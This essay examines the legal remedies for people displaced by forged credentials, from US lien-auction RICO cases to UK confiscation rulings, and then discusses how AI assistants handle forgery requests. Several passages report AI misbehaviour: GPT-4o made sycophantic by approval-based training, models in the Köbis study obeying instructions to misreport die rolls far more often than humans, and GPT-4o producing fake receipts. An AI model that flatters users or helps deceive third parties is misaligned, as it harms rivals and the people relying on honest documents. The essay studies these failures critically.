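Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, auctions liens on properties whose owners haven't paid their property tax. A lien is a claim on the property for the unpaid amount. The buyer pays the tax and can take the property if the owner doesn't pay within two or three years. Buyers bid the penalty they would charge the owner, and the lowest bid wins. Many properties are worth so much more than the tax that several buyers bid zero, and the county doesn't accept negative bids, so it has to share the liens among the tied bidders. In *Phoenix Bond & Indemnity Co. v. Bridge* (2007), the Seventh Circuit gives the example of someone who bids on ten properties, each with five tied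 bids, and gets two of them.

A buyer with several agents at an auction would get more than a fair share of the liens, so the county allowed each buyer only one agent and required a sworn statement of compliance. Two regular buyers, Phoenix Bond and BCS Services, alleged that a rival, Sabre Group, had arranged for related firms to swear falsely that they were independent, bid at the auctions, and pass the liens they won to Sabre.

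Suppose ten tied bidders share 1,400 liens in strict rotation, so each gets 140. If one of them secretly enters four extra bidders, the county divides the liens among 14, and each gets 100. The cheat ends up with 500, and the 360 extra liens come from the nine honest bidders, who lose 40 each. The size of each honest bidder's loss is certain, even though nobody can say which 40 liens that bidder would have won.

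Phoenix Bond and BCS sued in 2005 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). SCOTUSblog's *Opinion Recap* explains that Congress passed this law to fight the mob but worded it so broadly that it covers all sorts of bad behaviour. People can sue for three times their loss if a pattern of certain crimes, including mail fraud, injures them in their business or property. A district court dismissed the case because Sabre had lied to the county, not to the other bidders.

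In *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity Co.* (2008, reproduced on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a fraud can directly injure people who never relied on the lie. Somebody normally has to have relied on it, and here the county had. He cited an 1876 New York case in which the plaintiffs had arranged to buy a large quantity of cheese. The defendant told the seller they no longer wanted it, then bought it himself. The court let them recover damages although he had lied only to the seller. Colin did something similar to Ruth, though he lied about himself rather than about her.

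Two years earlier, a competitor's claim had failed in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Anza v. Ideal Steel Supply Corp.* (2006). Ideal Steel and National Steel each had a store in Queens and another in the Bronx. Ideal alleged that National didn't charge sales tax to customers who paid cash, which let it undercut Ideal without reducing its own profit, and that National hid this from New York State in false tax returns.

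The Court ruled that the direct victim of the false returns was New York, which had lost the tax. National might have cut its prices, and Ideal might have lost customers, for reasons unrelated to the fraud. A judge would have had to work out how much of the price cut came from the fraud, and then how many sales Ideal lost because of that part. New York could sue for the missing tax, which would be much easier to calculate.

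The lien auction was different because the number of liens was fixed. Each extra lien that Sabre got was one that another bidder missed, whereas a customer who stopped buying from Ideal might have gone to a third shop or cancelled a building project. The county also had no loss of its own to sue over. The Department of Justice explained in a brief to the Supreme Court that the fraud affected who got the liens but not how much money the county collected.

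A job is like a lien in that giving it to Colin directly deprives Ruth of it. But an employer that hires a fabricator is often harmed too, since it pays a full salary to someone it wouldn't have chosen. A court might therefore decide, as in *Anza*, that the employer should bring the suit rather than Ruth.

Thomas had disagreed with that part of *Anza*, and his reasoning would help Ruth. He argued that New York and Ideal could both be direct victims, because Ideal lost business through National's low prices and not through New York's loss of tax. Similarly, Ruth's loss doesn't depend on the manager's, because she would have lost the job even if Colin's work had been worth his salary.

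RICO itself would probably not help her, because it requires a pattern of crimes and Colin forged only one reference. She would also have to persuade a court that a job she never had was part of her business or property.

Even if the law counts Ruth as a victim, it probably won't count the people who lose out because of her loss. When the lien dispute returned to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, Judge Posner (2011) explained in *BCS Services, Incorporated, et al v. Heartwood 88, Incorporated, et al* why the law usually limits recovery to the first victims. Suppose an honest bidder wins so few liens that it has to dismiss an employee. The employee can't sue the cheats. If he could, it would be hard to stop the college his son can no longer afford from suing too, or the shop where the son would have bought his books. Wrongdoers can't foresee such distant losses, so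 liability for them would hardly deter anyone. Remote victims would also compete with the first victims for the wrongdoer's money. In 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected New York City's RICO claim over uncollected taxes for a similar reason, repeating that the law generally doesn't "go beyond the first step".

In the chain of three clinics, this rule would let only Ruth sue Colin. She could claim just £2,000 a year, because a court would normally subtract her new salary in Beverley. Priya could claim nothing, even though she lost £25,000 a year.

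American price-fixing law offers a partial answer to this problem. Posner explains that dealers who buy from a price-fixing cartel can claim the full overcharge, even if they passed much of it on to customers who cannot sue. If courts treated jobs the same way, Ruth could claim the whole Hull salary of £29,000. That would discourage Colin, but Ruth would get far more than she lost and Priya would still get nothing.

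### Proving that the lie made the difference

The Supreme Court had assumed that the county shared out the liens in strict rotation. In fact, the auctioneers tried to see whose hand went up first and often had to guess, and bidders lobbied for seats where they would be easier to spot. The district judge dismissed the case a second time, partly because he thought the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the extra hands had cost them any liens.

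Posner reversed this decision too. He pointed out that when an auctioneer sells enough liens, picking bidders at random gives them nearly the same shares as strict rotation. In the example with 1,400 liens, an honest bidder would win between about 118 and 162 liens in 95% of auctions if there were ten bidders, and between about 81 and 119 if there were 14. The cheating only lowers an honest bidder's chance of winning any single lien from 10% to about 7%, but its effect would be clear over a whole auction.

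By then, the plaintiffs were accusing three groups of bidders, which together had up to 13 people bidding when they should have had three. Over six years, these groups won 41% of the 96,000 liens that went for zero, while the two plaintiffs won 7%. The plaintiffs had evidence that they themselves had bid on at least 72% of the liens the groups won.

Posner reasoned that three honest hands should win 50% more liens than two, which would give the groups 10.5%. That figure is slightly too low, because everyone else's share would also have grown without the extra hands. If the shares had stayed in proportion, the groups would have won about 15% and the plaintiffs about 10%. But 41% is still far above both estimates of the groups' honest share.

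Ruth couldn't use statistics like these because she competed with Colin only once. She would need evidence about that particular decision, such as the manager's notes or testimony. Even good evidence may not identify the loser, as in the case of Jon Andrewes, who lied to get a job running a hospice. According to the UK Supreme Court, he was one of only two candidates interviewed, but the other wouldn't necessarily have got the job without him. The chair of trustees said the hospice would have advertised the job again if the candidates had lacked significant relevant experience. If the other candidate lacked it too, the job might have gone to someone who hadn't applied the first time.

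Ruth wouldn't have to rule out every other explanation for losing the job. Posner held that the bidders needed to show only that they had probably lost liens because of the fraud, and that the cheats had to prove that something else was responsible. The cheats had speculated, for example, that the county might have found out about the extra bidders but let them continue. Likewise, if Ruth had good evidence that she was next in line, Colin would need evidence for any claim that the manager would have hired him anyway.

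The case reached a jury, which found for the honest bidders. Posner (2013), in *BCS Services, Incorporated v. MD Sass Investors Services*, upheld the verdict. One defendant, Gray, wanted the court to calculate BCS's honest share of the 2003 auction by leaving out only the liens that Gray had won. Counting the other cheats' liens would have reduced that share from 12.45% to 5.2%. Posner refused, because those liens had been won dishonestly too. On the same reasoning, if forged scores from Doyle, Ellis and Frost together keep out the true 10th applicant, Doyle couldn't escape liability by arguing that Ellis and Frost would have kept her out anyway.

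The honest bidders also had a claim under Illinois law for intentional interference with a business opportunity, which might suit a displaced applicant better than RICO. The district judge had rejected the claim because the bidders couldn't have expected to win any specific lien, but Posner thought it was enough that they expected to receive liens from the county at honest auctions. An applicant might similarly argue that she expected an honest chance of a job from a particular employer. But the bidders were established businesses that won liens regularly, and a court might think one job application too uncertain to count.

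### What a lost chance is worth

American courts require less exact proof of the size of a loss once a claimant has proved that there was one. BCS and Phoenix Bond had poor records of their unsuccessful bids because they hadn't known that anyone was cheating them. A video of part of the 2007 auction showed that they had bid on fewer liens than they had planned to. Their expert therefore cut his estimates of their bids at all the auctions by 19.3% for BCS and 22.3% for Phoenix Bond. Posner accepted this rough correction because the cheats' misconduct had made an accurate calculation impossible.

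The expert's main formula gave a higher estimate of the honest bidders' losses. He divided the number of liens each plaintiff had won by the number all the honest bidders had won, then multiplied by the number each defendant had won. In the invented auction, each honest bidder won 100 of the 900 liens that went to honest bidders, or one-ninth. One-ninth of the cheat's 500 liens is about 56, but each honest bidder lost only 40. The formula gives the higher figure because it compares the auction with one the cheat never entered, so it also shares out the 140 liens he would have won honestly. That comparison had some basis, because a county official testified that the county would have barred anyone it caught breaking the rule.

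The 1911 English case *Chaplin v Hicks* put a value on a chance in a single contest. Hicks, an actor and theatre manager, had advertised a beauty contest in a newspaper. Readers would vote, and he would interview the 50 most popular contestants and employ 12 of them. Chaplin, an actress, reached the last 50, but her invitation to the interview arrived too late for her to attend. A jury awarded her £100. Hicks appealed, arguing that nobody could calculate what her chance was worth.

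In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 to a finalist who had lost her chance at a job. The judges accepted that nobody could now reconstruct the choice that would have decided the result, but held that her chance still had value. If the finalists were equally likely to win, she had a 24% chance, and the award implies a value of about £417 for each job.

*McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) explains that courts usually decide what happened in the past on the balance of probabilities, treating anything more likely than not as true. Chances matter when they estimate future losses. If the court had asked whether Chaplin, one of 50 finalists for 12 jobs, would more likely than not have won, she would have got nothing. The other 49 would also have got nothing if Hicks had failed to invite them too, even though the finalists would have lost 12 jobs between them.

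The value of her chance was still very uncertain. *Chaplin v Hicks* (2021), a lawyer's commentary on the case, points out that she missed the wages but didn't have to do the work, and was free to look for another job. She may also have lost a chance of stardom, and the contest's 6,000 applicants suggest that the jobs were better than the alternatives. The judgment didn't discuss any of these points.

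Posner gives American examples of the same approach. If a builder's negligence makes a casino collapse just after someone has bet on red, the gambler can claim about 48.6% of the possible payout. In a real discrimination case, four equally qualified employees missed out on the same promotion, and the court held that each was entitled to 25% of the pay it would have brought.

A rejected job applicant seldom has such a claim. Chaplin had a contract with Hicks, who broke his promise to give the finalists a chance. Ruth's manager did consider her application, and an employer who advertises a job doesn't usually enter into a contract with everyone who applies. Colin promised Ruth nothing, so although she may have a moral claim to fair consideration, she has no contract to enforce against him. The four employees' claim rested instead on discrimination law, which gave them rights against their employer.

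A scholarship with published rules might create a contract between the funder and the applicants. Even then, an applicant who lost to a forger would have a contract only with the funder, which might have done everything it promised. She would need a different legal claim to sue the forger.

Many claims would also be too small to pursue. Suppose Ruth had a 60% chance of the Hull job and would have kept it for three years, earning £2,000 a year more than she does in Beverley. Her lost chance is worth £3,600. BCS and Phoenix Bond took eight years and a four-week trial to win about $7 million from the two remaining groups of defendants. The judge added about $13 million for their legal fees and expenses.

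### When the selector or the state gets the money

Criminal courts can take money from people who fabricate credentials without any applicant having to sue, but they don't usually give it to the displaced applicant. The judge who sentenced Andrewes to two years in prison said his dishonesty had denied other people the jobs he got. Another judge later ordered him to pay £96,737.24, which was all he had available. The court divided the money among the hospice and the two NHS trusts he had deceived, in proportion to what each had paid him.

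Andrewes appealed, arguing that he had earned his salary by doing the work. He had received about £643,600 after tax from the three organisations, and the hospice had regularly rated his performance as strong or outstanding. The UK Supreme Court decided that confiscating all his pay would punish him twice, since his employers had already had the benefit of his work, but that letting him keep it all would allow him to profit from his lies. It therefore based the confiscation on the difference between what he earned and what he would have earned honestly. Someone who lied about having the licence to work as a surgeon or pilot could lose the whole salary, because doing the job without one would have been illegal.

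The Court put Andrewes's profit at £244,569, which looks too high. It took 38% of his total earnings because his salary had risen by 38%, from £54,361 to £75,000. But the increase was only 27.5% of the new salary, so the profit would have been about £177,000. The mistake made no difference in his case because he had less than either amount.

Neither figure measures what another candidate lost. Andrewes may have cost the next-best candidate £1,000 a year if she was already earning £74,000, or £75,000 a year if she was out of work. English law allows a criminal court to order compensation for any "loss or damage resulting from that offence", which sounds broad enough to include her, but a court couldn't easily award her anything without knowing who she was.

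The UK Supreme Court also described an earlier case, *R v Sale*, in which the courts came close to valuing rivals' losses. Sale's company won contracts from Network Rail by bribing one of its managers. The Court of Appeal said that a confiscation order could include both the company's profit of about £200,000 and the value of the market share it had gained at its competitors' expense. There were no findings about that value, so the court confiscated only the profit. Confiscating the rest would have deprived Sale of his advantage, but his competitors would not have received the money.

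In March 2019 Duke University agreed to pay the US government $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal grants. A former employee who had sued on the government's behalf received $33.75 million of this. Scientists whose applications for the same funds had been rejected received nothing from the settlement. Some of them may have lost grants because of the data, but identifying them would have been very hard.

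Karima Manji's repayments likewise went to the Inuit organisations she had defrauded, which can at least award the money to other Inuit students. A hospice that recovers part of a salary will probably spend it on patients rather than use it to compensate a candidate it interviewed ten years earlier.

### Removing the fabricator and filling the place

The Indian Supreme Court paid more attention to displaced applicants in *Food Corporation of India v. Jagdish Balaram Bahira* (2017), which concerned people who won reserved jobs or university places on invalid claims about their caste or tribe. The court reasoned that selecting an ineligible person gives him scarce public resources and violates the rights of eligible people. It held that under Maharashtra state law, he must lose the benefit even if he has held the job for years. He must lose it even if he made the claim honestly, because the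 place was never meant for him.

The court's concern for genuine candidates was a reason for removing the wrong people. The ruling didn't identify the candidates who had missed out or award them the jobs. Each remedy does something different for them:

| Remedy | What the fabricator loses | What the displaced applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The place, from then on | Nothing, unless the selector offers it to her |
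| An offer to the next applicant | Nothing beyond the place | The place, or what remains of it |
| Damages | Money to match her loss | Money, if she can prove her claim and afford to sue |
| Confiscation | His profit, if he still has enough money | Usually nothing |

The most direct remedy is to remove the fabricator and offer the place to the next applicant, but it has to happen quickly. If the Hull practice catches Colin in his first week, the manager can probably still offer Ruth the job. After a month, Ruth has the job in Beverley and may not want to move again. If she refuses, the vacancy will help Sam or Priya only if the manager knows to ask them.

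The later a fixed-term place becomes available, the less of the term remains. A student who learns in the second week of a course that a place has come free can usually catch up, but in the third year the university can offer her only a fresh start. By then she may have taken another degree or had children. Chen Chunxiu found out about her impostor only after 16 years. A fabricated grant application may come to light only after the recipient has spent the money on equipment and salaries, and the funder can then reallocate only what it recovers.

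The selector may also have thrown away its scores, in which case it can't tell who was next in line. Even with the scores, it needs to check that the next applicant was honest, since she may have used forged credentials to place just below the cutoff, as Ellis did.

Reallocating a position years later can also be unfair to new applicants. Andrewes held his job at the hospice from December 2004 to March 2015. If the hospice had then given the job to the runner-up from 2004 without advertising it, it would have made amends to her at the expense of whoever would have won an open competition in 2015. A university may be able to avoid this by creating an extra place for the student it wrongly rejected.

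## What an AI assistant owes the absent rival

Colin can tell a chatbot that he has never worked at a veterinary clinic and ask it to forge a glowing reference from the manager of one. Ruth may be asking the same chatbot to check the spelling in her application for the same job. Colin will be annoyed if the assistant refuses, but it can't connect the two conversations, so it can at most infer that a rival like Ruth probably exists.

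Careers advisers sometimes have two clients who want the same job. An adviser can polish both applications in good conscience, because she is making the best true case for each client. If she forges a reference for one, she cheats the other. An assistant with millions of users must often be helping people who are competing for the same job.

Forgery also can't benefit an assistant's users as a group when they compete with each other. Suppose Colin and Ruth are the only applicants and must agree on a rule for the assistant before either knows who will have the better references. Allowing forgery wouldn't raise their combined chance of getting the job, which is already 100%. It would only make the job more likely to go to whichever of them was more willing to lie.

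### Why user approval misses the rival's loss

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. According to the study, OpenAI said that changes including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

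Suppose a developer trained an assistant on such ratings alone. Colin gives a thumbs-up for his forged reference, and Ruth gives one for her corrected spelling. Three weeks later the practice rejects Ruth, but she doesn't know why and can't record the rejection in the ratings. The developer's data therefore shows two satisfied users. If the assistant had refused Colin's request, one of them would have been dissatisfied, so training would push the assistant towards forgery.

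Asking for the ratings later would help with flattery but not with forgery. A user flattered into a bad business plan may regret it within a year, but by then Colin has earned a year's salary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants its models to consider how the user might respond after more thought, for instance when the user is about to send an angry email. This protects Ruth only if more thought would change Colin's mind. It might, if the assistant told him that Jon Andrewes went to prison for lying to get a hospice job.

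Developers therefore have to account for the rival's loss in training some other way. If Colin's rating gives a forgery one point and a refusal minus one, a second rater who considers third parties must deduct more than two points from the forgery for the refusal to score higher. Developers can also train models on written principles, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published theirs.

### What the published rules cover

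Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (PDF version dated January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Colin would be what Anthropic calls a principal, someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Ruth would be a third party, whose interests count even though Claude isn't working for her. The company compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

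Anthropic's honesty standards for Claude rule out even white lies, but they apply only to what Claude itself sincerely asserts. They don't cover the letter Colin asked for, which he will send in someone else's name. Anthropic treats helping someone else deceive as a question of harm, and it doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive or harmful documents or to help people who are trying to deceive or harm others.

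That seems to cover a forged reference, but Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh costs against benefits, including how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how directly Claude causes it and whether Claude's help makes any difference. Some of these favour helping Colin, because only one person loses the job and Colin, not Claude, submits the letter. The severity of Ruth's loss counts against helping him. Anthropic doesn't say how much weight each consideration should get, and forgery isn't one of the seven things it absolutely forbids Claude to do, so Claude has to use its judgment.

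OpenAI has separate rules for its users and its models. The rules for users, *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, bar people from using its services for "academic dishonesty" or for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They don't name forged documents, but sending a landlord a fake payslip is plainly deceit. The same passage bars uses that interfere with people's ability to get an education. A student who loses a university place to a forger could argue that this covers her case, though OpenAI may have had more direct interference in mind.

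The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Spec, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and attend to the circumstances of those affected. The assistant can foresee Ruth's loss even though it can't know her name.

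Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in the new version in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

In that example, ChatGPT would be telling the lie itself, and the user hadn't asked for one. The right response is less clear when a student asks for a letter about a dead grandmother and will send it himself. Mowshowitz complains that several reasons already support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The airline example seems to have this fault. OpenAI also admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent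 at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The assistant can accept that Colin wants the job and has thought it over, and still refuse to help him take it from someone else by fraud. Colin might call the refusal paternalistic, since OpenAI warns its models against substituting their own judgment for the user's, but the refusal doesn't depend on any theory about what he really wants.

### Delegating a lie

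In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how people behave when they can get a machine to cheat for them (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). In one task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

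The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote explicit rules for what to report after each roll. Others chose honest or dishonest example data for it to learn from. A third group set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% with explicit rules, about half with example data, and between 12% and 16% with the dial.

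An applicant who would never type "say I worked at a clinic in York for three years" might type "make my application as strong as possible" and then keep the clinic that the assistant invented. An assistant that fills gaps with plausible inventions can let applicants lie without asking it to. If it asks for the missing facts instead, an applicant who wants to lie has to state the lie.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an AI model. People didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models obeyed more often. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though obeying earned them money. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied from about 60% of the time to almost always, depending on the model and task.

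Specifically banning cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat more than a general reminder to behave ethically. The ban worked best in the user's own message, but a user who wants to cheat wouldn't include it. All four models are well behind those available in late 2026, so current compliance could be quite different. The false reports in the die task took money from the researchers' budget, not from a rival.

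TechCrunch tried something closer to a forged document in March 2025, in *ChatGPT's new image generator is really good at faking receipts*. Its reporter got GPT-4o to produce a receipt for a real restaurant chain, though with mistakes in punctuation and arithmetic. OpenAI replied that its images carry metadata identifying them as made by ChatGPT, and that fake receipts have honest uses, such as teaching people about money. But a landlord looking at a printed payslip can't see any metadata. We also can't infer from one reporter's attempt how often assistants refuse such requests.

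### Whether the helper shares the wrong

The case against helping Colin is that it would make the assistant complicit. Someone who knowingly supplies what another person needs to commit a wrong, without a good enough reason, shares in that wrong. Colin has told the assistant that he never worked at the clinic and that he'll send the letter to an employer, so writing it would help him wrong Ruth.

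Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be blamed, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The company that runs the assistant decides in advance how to train it to handle requests like Colin's. If the company knows its product forges references on request and does nothing, people can blame the company.

Colin is responsible for his lie, but a helper can be fully responsible for it too. A court jailed David Grundy for selling forged certificates, although his customers were the ones who used them. Anthropic does regard direct harm as generally worse than harm that someone else chooses to do with Claude's help. In its example, a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class is less culpable than one who breaks into a house. Writing Colin's reference is more like cutting a key for a man who has said which house he plans to burgle, because the assistant knows how the reference will be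 used.

Colin could also get the letter from another assistant, or from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Suppose 1,000 people ask for forged references for 1,000 different jobs, and each forgery would raise the person's chance from 8% to 20%. If the assistant writes them all, other applicants lose 120 jobs on average. If it refuses, and 700 people get their forgeries elsewhere while 300 apply honestly, its refusal saves 36 of those jobs. If only 50 apply honestly, it saves six. So refusing does less good when other tools are available, but it still does some. And if every developer let its assistant comply because the others would, no assistant would refuse.

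The assistant also can't check what it is told. Colin could say that he did work at the clinic and that the manager had asked him to draft the letter. If the assistant believes him and helps, at least part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to Colin. Anthropic takes this view, and says Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of what it has been told. But this excuses the assistant only if it has no good reason to suspect a lie, which isn't the case when Colin has already admitted that he never worked there.

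Finally, a single forged reference usually doesn't change the outcome. With the figures above, Colin would get the same result without it about seven times in eight, but the rest of the time an honest applicant loses the whole job.

### The same answer to a thousand people

A human friend who forges one reference may never do it again. An assistant that agrees to Colin's request will probably agree when other people ask for the same thing, so choosing its answer is like choosing a policy. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask what response would be best for all of them.

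Considering absent rivals can favour helping an applicant. Suppose 1,000 people, each applying for a different job, ask the assistant to improve their description of two years on a hotel reception desk. 100 of them never worked in a hotel, but the assistant can't tell which. With its help, each liar's false claim would raise his chance of getting the job by five percentage points. If it refused, he wouldn't make the claim. Each honest applicant's chance would fall by one percentage point if the assistant refused her while her rivals got similar help elsewhere. Refusing everyone would therefore stop liars from gaining five jobs on average, but honest applicants would lose nine.

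If the assistant refuses everyone, it stops the liars from taking five jobs on average, but the 900 honest users lose nine, so it should help. If *p* is the share of users who are lying, refusing prevents more job losses than it causes only when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so more than one in six users would have to be lying. If half the liars would use another tool, while honest users would give up, the threshold rises to about 29%.

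The calculation for Colin's request is very different. Nearly everyone who asks for a reference to send to an employer, and admits the job in it is invented, means to deceive that employer. A novelist who needs such a letter for a story can say so. The assistant can also offer to help everyone else with a truthful application, so refusing to write the forgery does little harm to honest people.

Thinking in terms of policies has limits. Somebody has to decide which requests count as similar. Farah lied about her religion to get past a landlord's illegal discrimination. A policy for everyone who lies on a tenancy form would count against her, but one for people facing discrimination would favor her. The figures are also guesses, because nobody has measured what share of people who ask for help with a hotel job are lying.

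If fabricators learn that the assistant will write any reference once they mention a referee's approval, more of the people who mention it will be lying. The policy argument shows that an assistant which writes all such letters will almost certainly keep some other applicants from getting jobs, but not that Colin's letter did.

Mistakes in a policy are also repeated. Suppose human advisers each wrongly refuse one honest person in five, for unrelated reasons. An honest person who asks ten of them will almost certainly find one who helps. But if a widely used assistant misreads her message, it may well misread it all ten times she sends it.

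### Seven requests

These are sensible responses to seven common requests, along with facts that would change them.

| Request | Response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the description of a real job | Write it | The user wants duties she never had |
| Add a degree the user doesn't have | Refuse | It is for a character in a story |
| Hide a gap caused by illness | Help to leave the illness out | The form requires a full work history |
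| Write a doctor's note for a real illness | Refuse | The doctor is the one asking |
| Draft a reference for a referee to approve | Write it as a draft | The referee won't see it |
| Raise the income on a payslip | Refuse | A payroll office is correcting its own mistake |
| Make a marked specimen for staff training | Make it | The user wants the mark removed |

When an assistant improves the description of a real job, the main risk is that it adds something false. "Answered the phone" can become "handled guest enquiries by phone", but it shouldn't become "increased bookings by 30%" unless the user supplied the figure. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without being asked, so an invented achievement is worse if the user didn't want it. The assistant can instead ask how many calls the user took on a busy day.

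Suppose a user who wants to claim a degree left university after two years of biology. The assistant can write "completed two years of a BSc in biology", list the relevant courses and look for employers who accept experience instead of a degree. She may also have a qualification she has forgotten, since many British universities award a diploma of higher education to students who leave after passing two years. She can check by emailing the university's registry.

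An applicant who spent two years in treatment for cancer can give dates in years instead of months, or write "career break". In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally stops employers from asking about health before they offer someone a job. The assistant shouldn't invent freelance work to fill the gap. If the form asks her to explain gaps, the assistant can suggest "I took time off for health reasons and am now ready to return", provided that's true.

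The doctor's note is a harder case, because the user really is ill. If he could easily have got a genuine note, a forged one may not displace anyone. But healthy students would send the assistant the same request, and the university wants a doctor's opinion, which the assistant can't give. The assistant can help him write to his tutor today, in his own name, with his symptoms, the date they started and a promise to send evidence later. It can also check whether he needs a note at all. British employees can certify their own illness for up to seven days, and some universities allow self-certified extensions.

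Busy referees often ask applicants to draft their own references. The assistant can write one from facts the user provides, leave the signature blank and mark anything the referee needs to confirm. It should keep the praise moderate, in case the referee signs in a hurry. If the selector forbids such drafts, or the user says the referee will never see the letter, the assistant can instead write a polite request for a reference that lists the work the user and referee did together.

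Kieran wants a payslip that overstates his income. The letting agent requires a yearly income of 30 times the monthly rent, so his real income of £27,000 qualifies him for a rent of up to £900 a month. The assistant can help him search for flats at that price. It can also draft a letter to the landlord that states his real income, encloses a record of rent paid on time and offers his aunt as a guarantor. That letter may get him the original flat in fair competition with Amal.

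A letting agency that trains staff to spot forged payslips has a good reason to want a fake one. The assistant can invent the employer and employee, and print "SPECIMEN" across the figures so that nobody can crop it out. It can also use a National Insurance number beginning with QQ, which the British authorities don't issue. If the trainer asks for a clean copy to make the exercise more realistic, the assistant can instead offer more specimens with typical errors, such as deductions that don't add up, because a clean copy would be as useful to Kieran as to the trainer.

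In all of these cases, the assistant should say openly what it won't do. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deliberately poor work while implying that it has done its best. An assistant that gave Kieran a clumsy forgery, hoping the agent would notice, would deceive him, and the agent might not notice.

The assistant also doesn't have to act as Ruth's representative. It needn't question every user about their past or warn the practice in Hull about Colin. Anthropic says Claude isn't the last line of defence against misuse, and the manager can still ring the clinic. The assistant owes Ruth much less than a lawyer would, but it does owe it to her not to write the forged reference that loses her the job.

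### When a refusal hurts an honest person

An assistant that refused all requests about certificates, payslips or sick notes would rarely help a forger, but it would fail many honest people. Suppose 1,000 users mention a lost degree certificate, and 50 of them want a forged copy while the other 950 want help replacing it or explaining the loss to an employer. Refusing them all would turn away 19 honest people for every forger.

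Anthropic warns against too much caution and says the risk of Claude being too unhelpful is as real as the risk of it being harmful. It lists faults such as refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm, assuming bad intentions, and lecturing people who didn't ask for ethical advice. A user who mentions a lost certificate may already have explained the loss to several suspicious officials.

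The burden also falls unevenly. A graduate whose parents are lawyers can ask them to look over a letter about a missing document. Samira, a pharmacist who fled Sudan without her papers, may have nobody to ask except the assistant. If her university's records have burned, she also can't order a replacement certificate.

Samira might ask the assistant to recreate the degree certificate she lost. It should refuse, because someone who had never studied pharmacy could send the same message, and a mistake about a pharmacist's training could kill a patient. But the refusal is a real loss to Samira, who did earn the degree, so the reply should not end there.

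The assistant can tell Samira about the European Qualifications Passport for Refugees, a Council of Europe scheme for people with missing documents. Assessors review an applicant's remaining papers, interview her about her education and describe the qualifications she probably holds. The passport wouldn't license Samira to work as a pharmacist, but it could help her apply for a course or another job. The Lisbon Recognition Convention of 1997 also requires member countries to try to develop fair ways of assessing refugees' qualifications when documents are missing.

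The assistant can also help her write a statement in her own name, listing the courses she took, the years she studied and the hospitals where she trained. Former classmates or teachers now abroad may be able to confirm parts of it, and the assistant can draft messages asking them to. If it refuses even this because the conversation mentions a missing degree, she may lose a pharmacy assistant's job to someone no better qualified who got help with their application.
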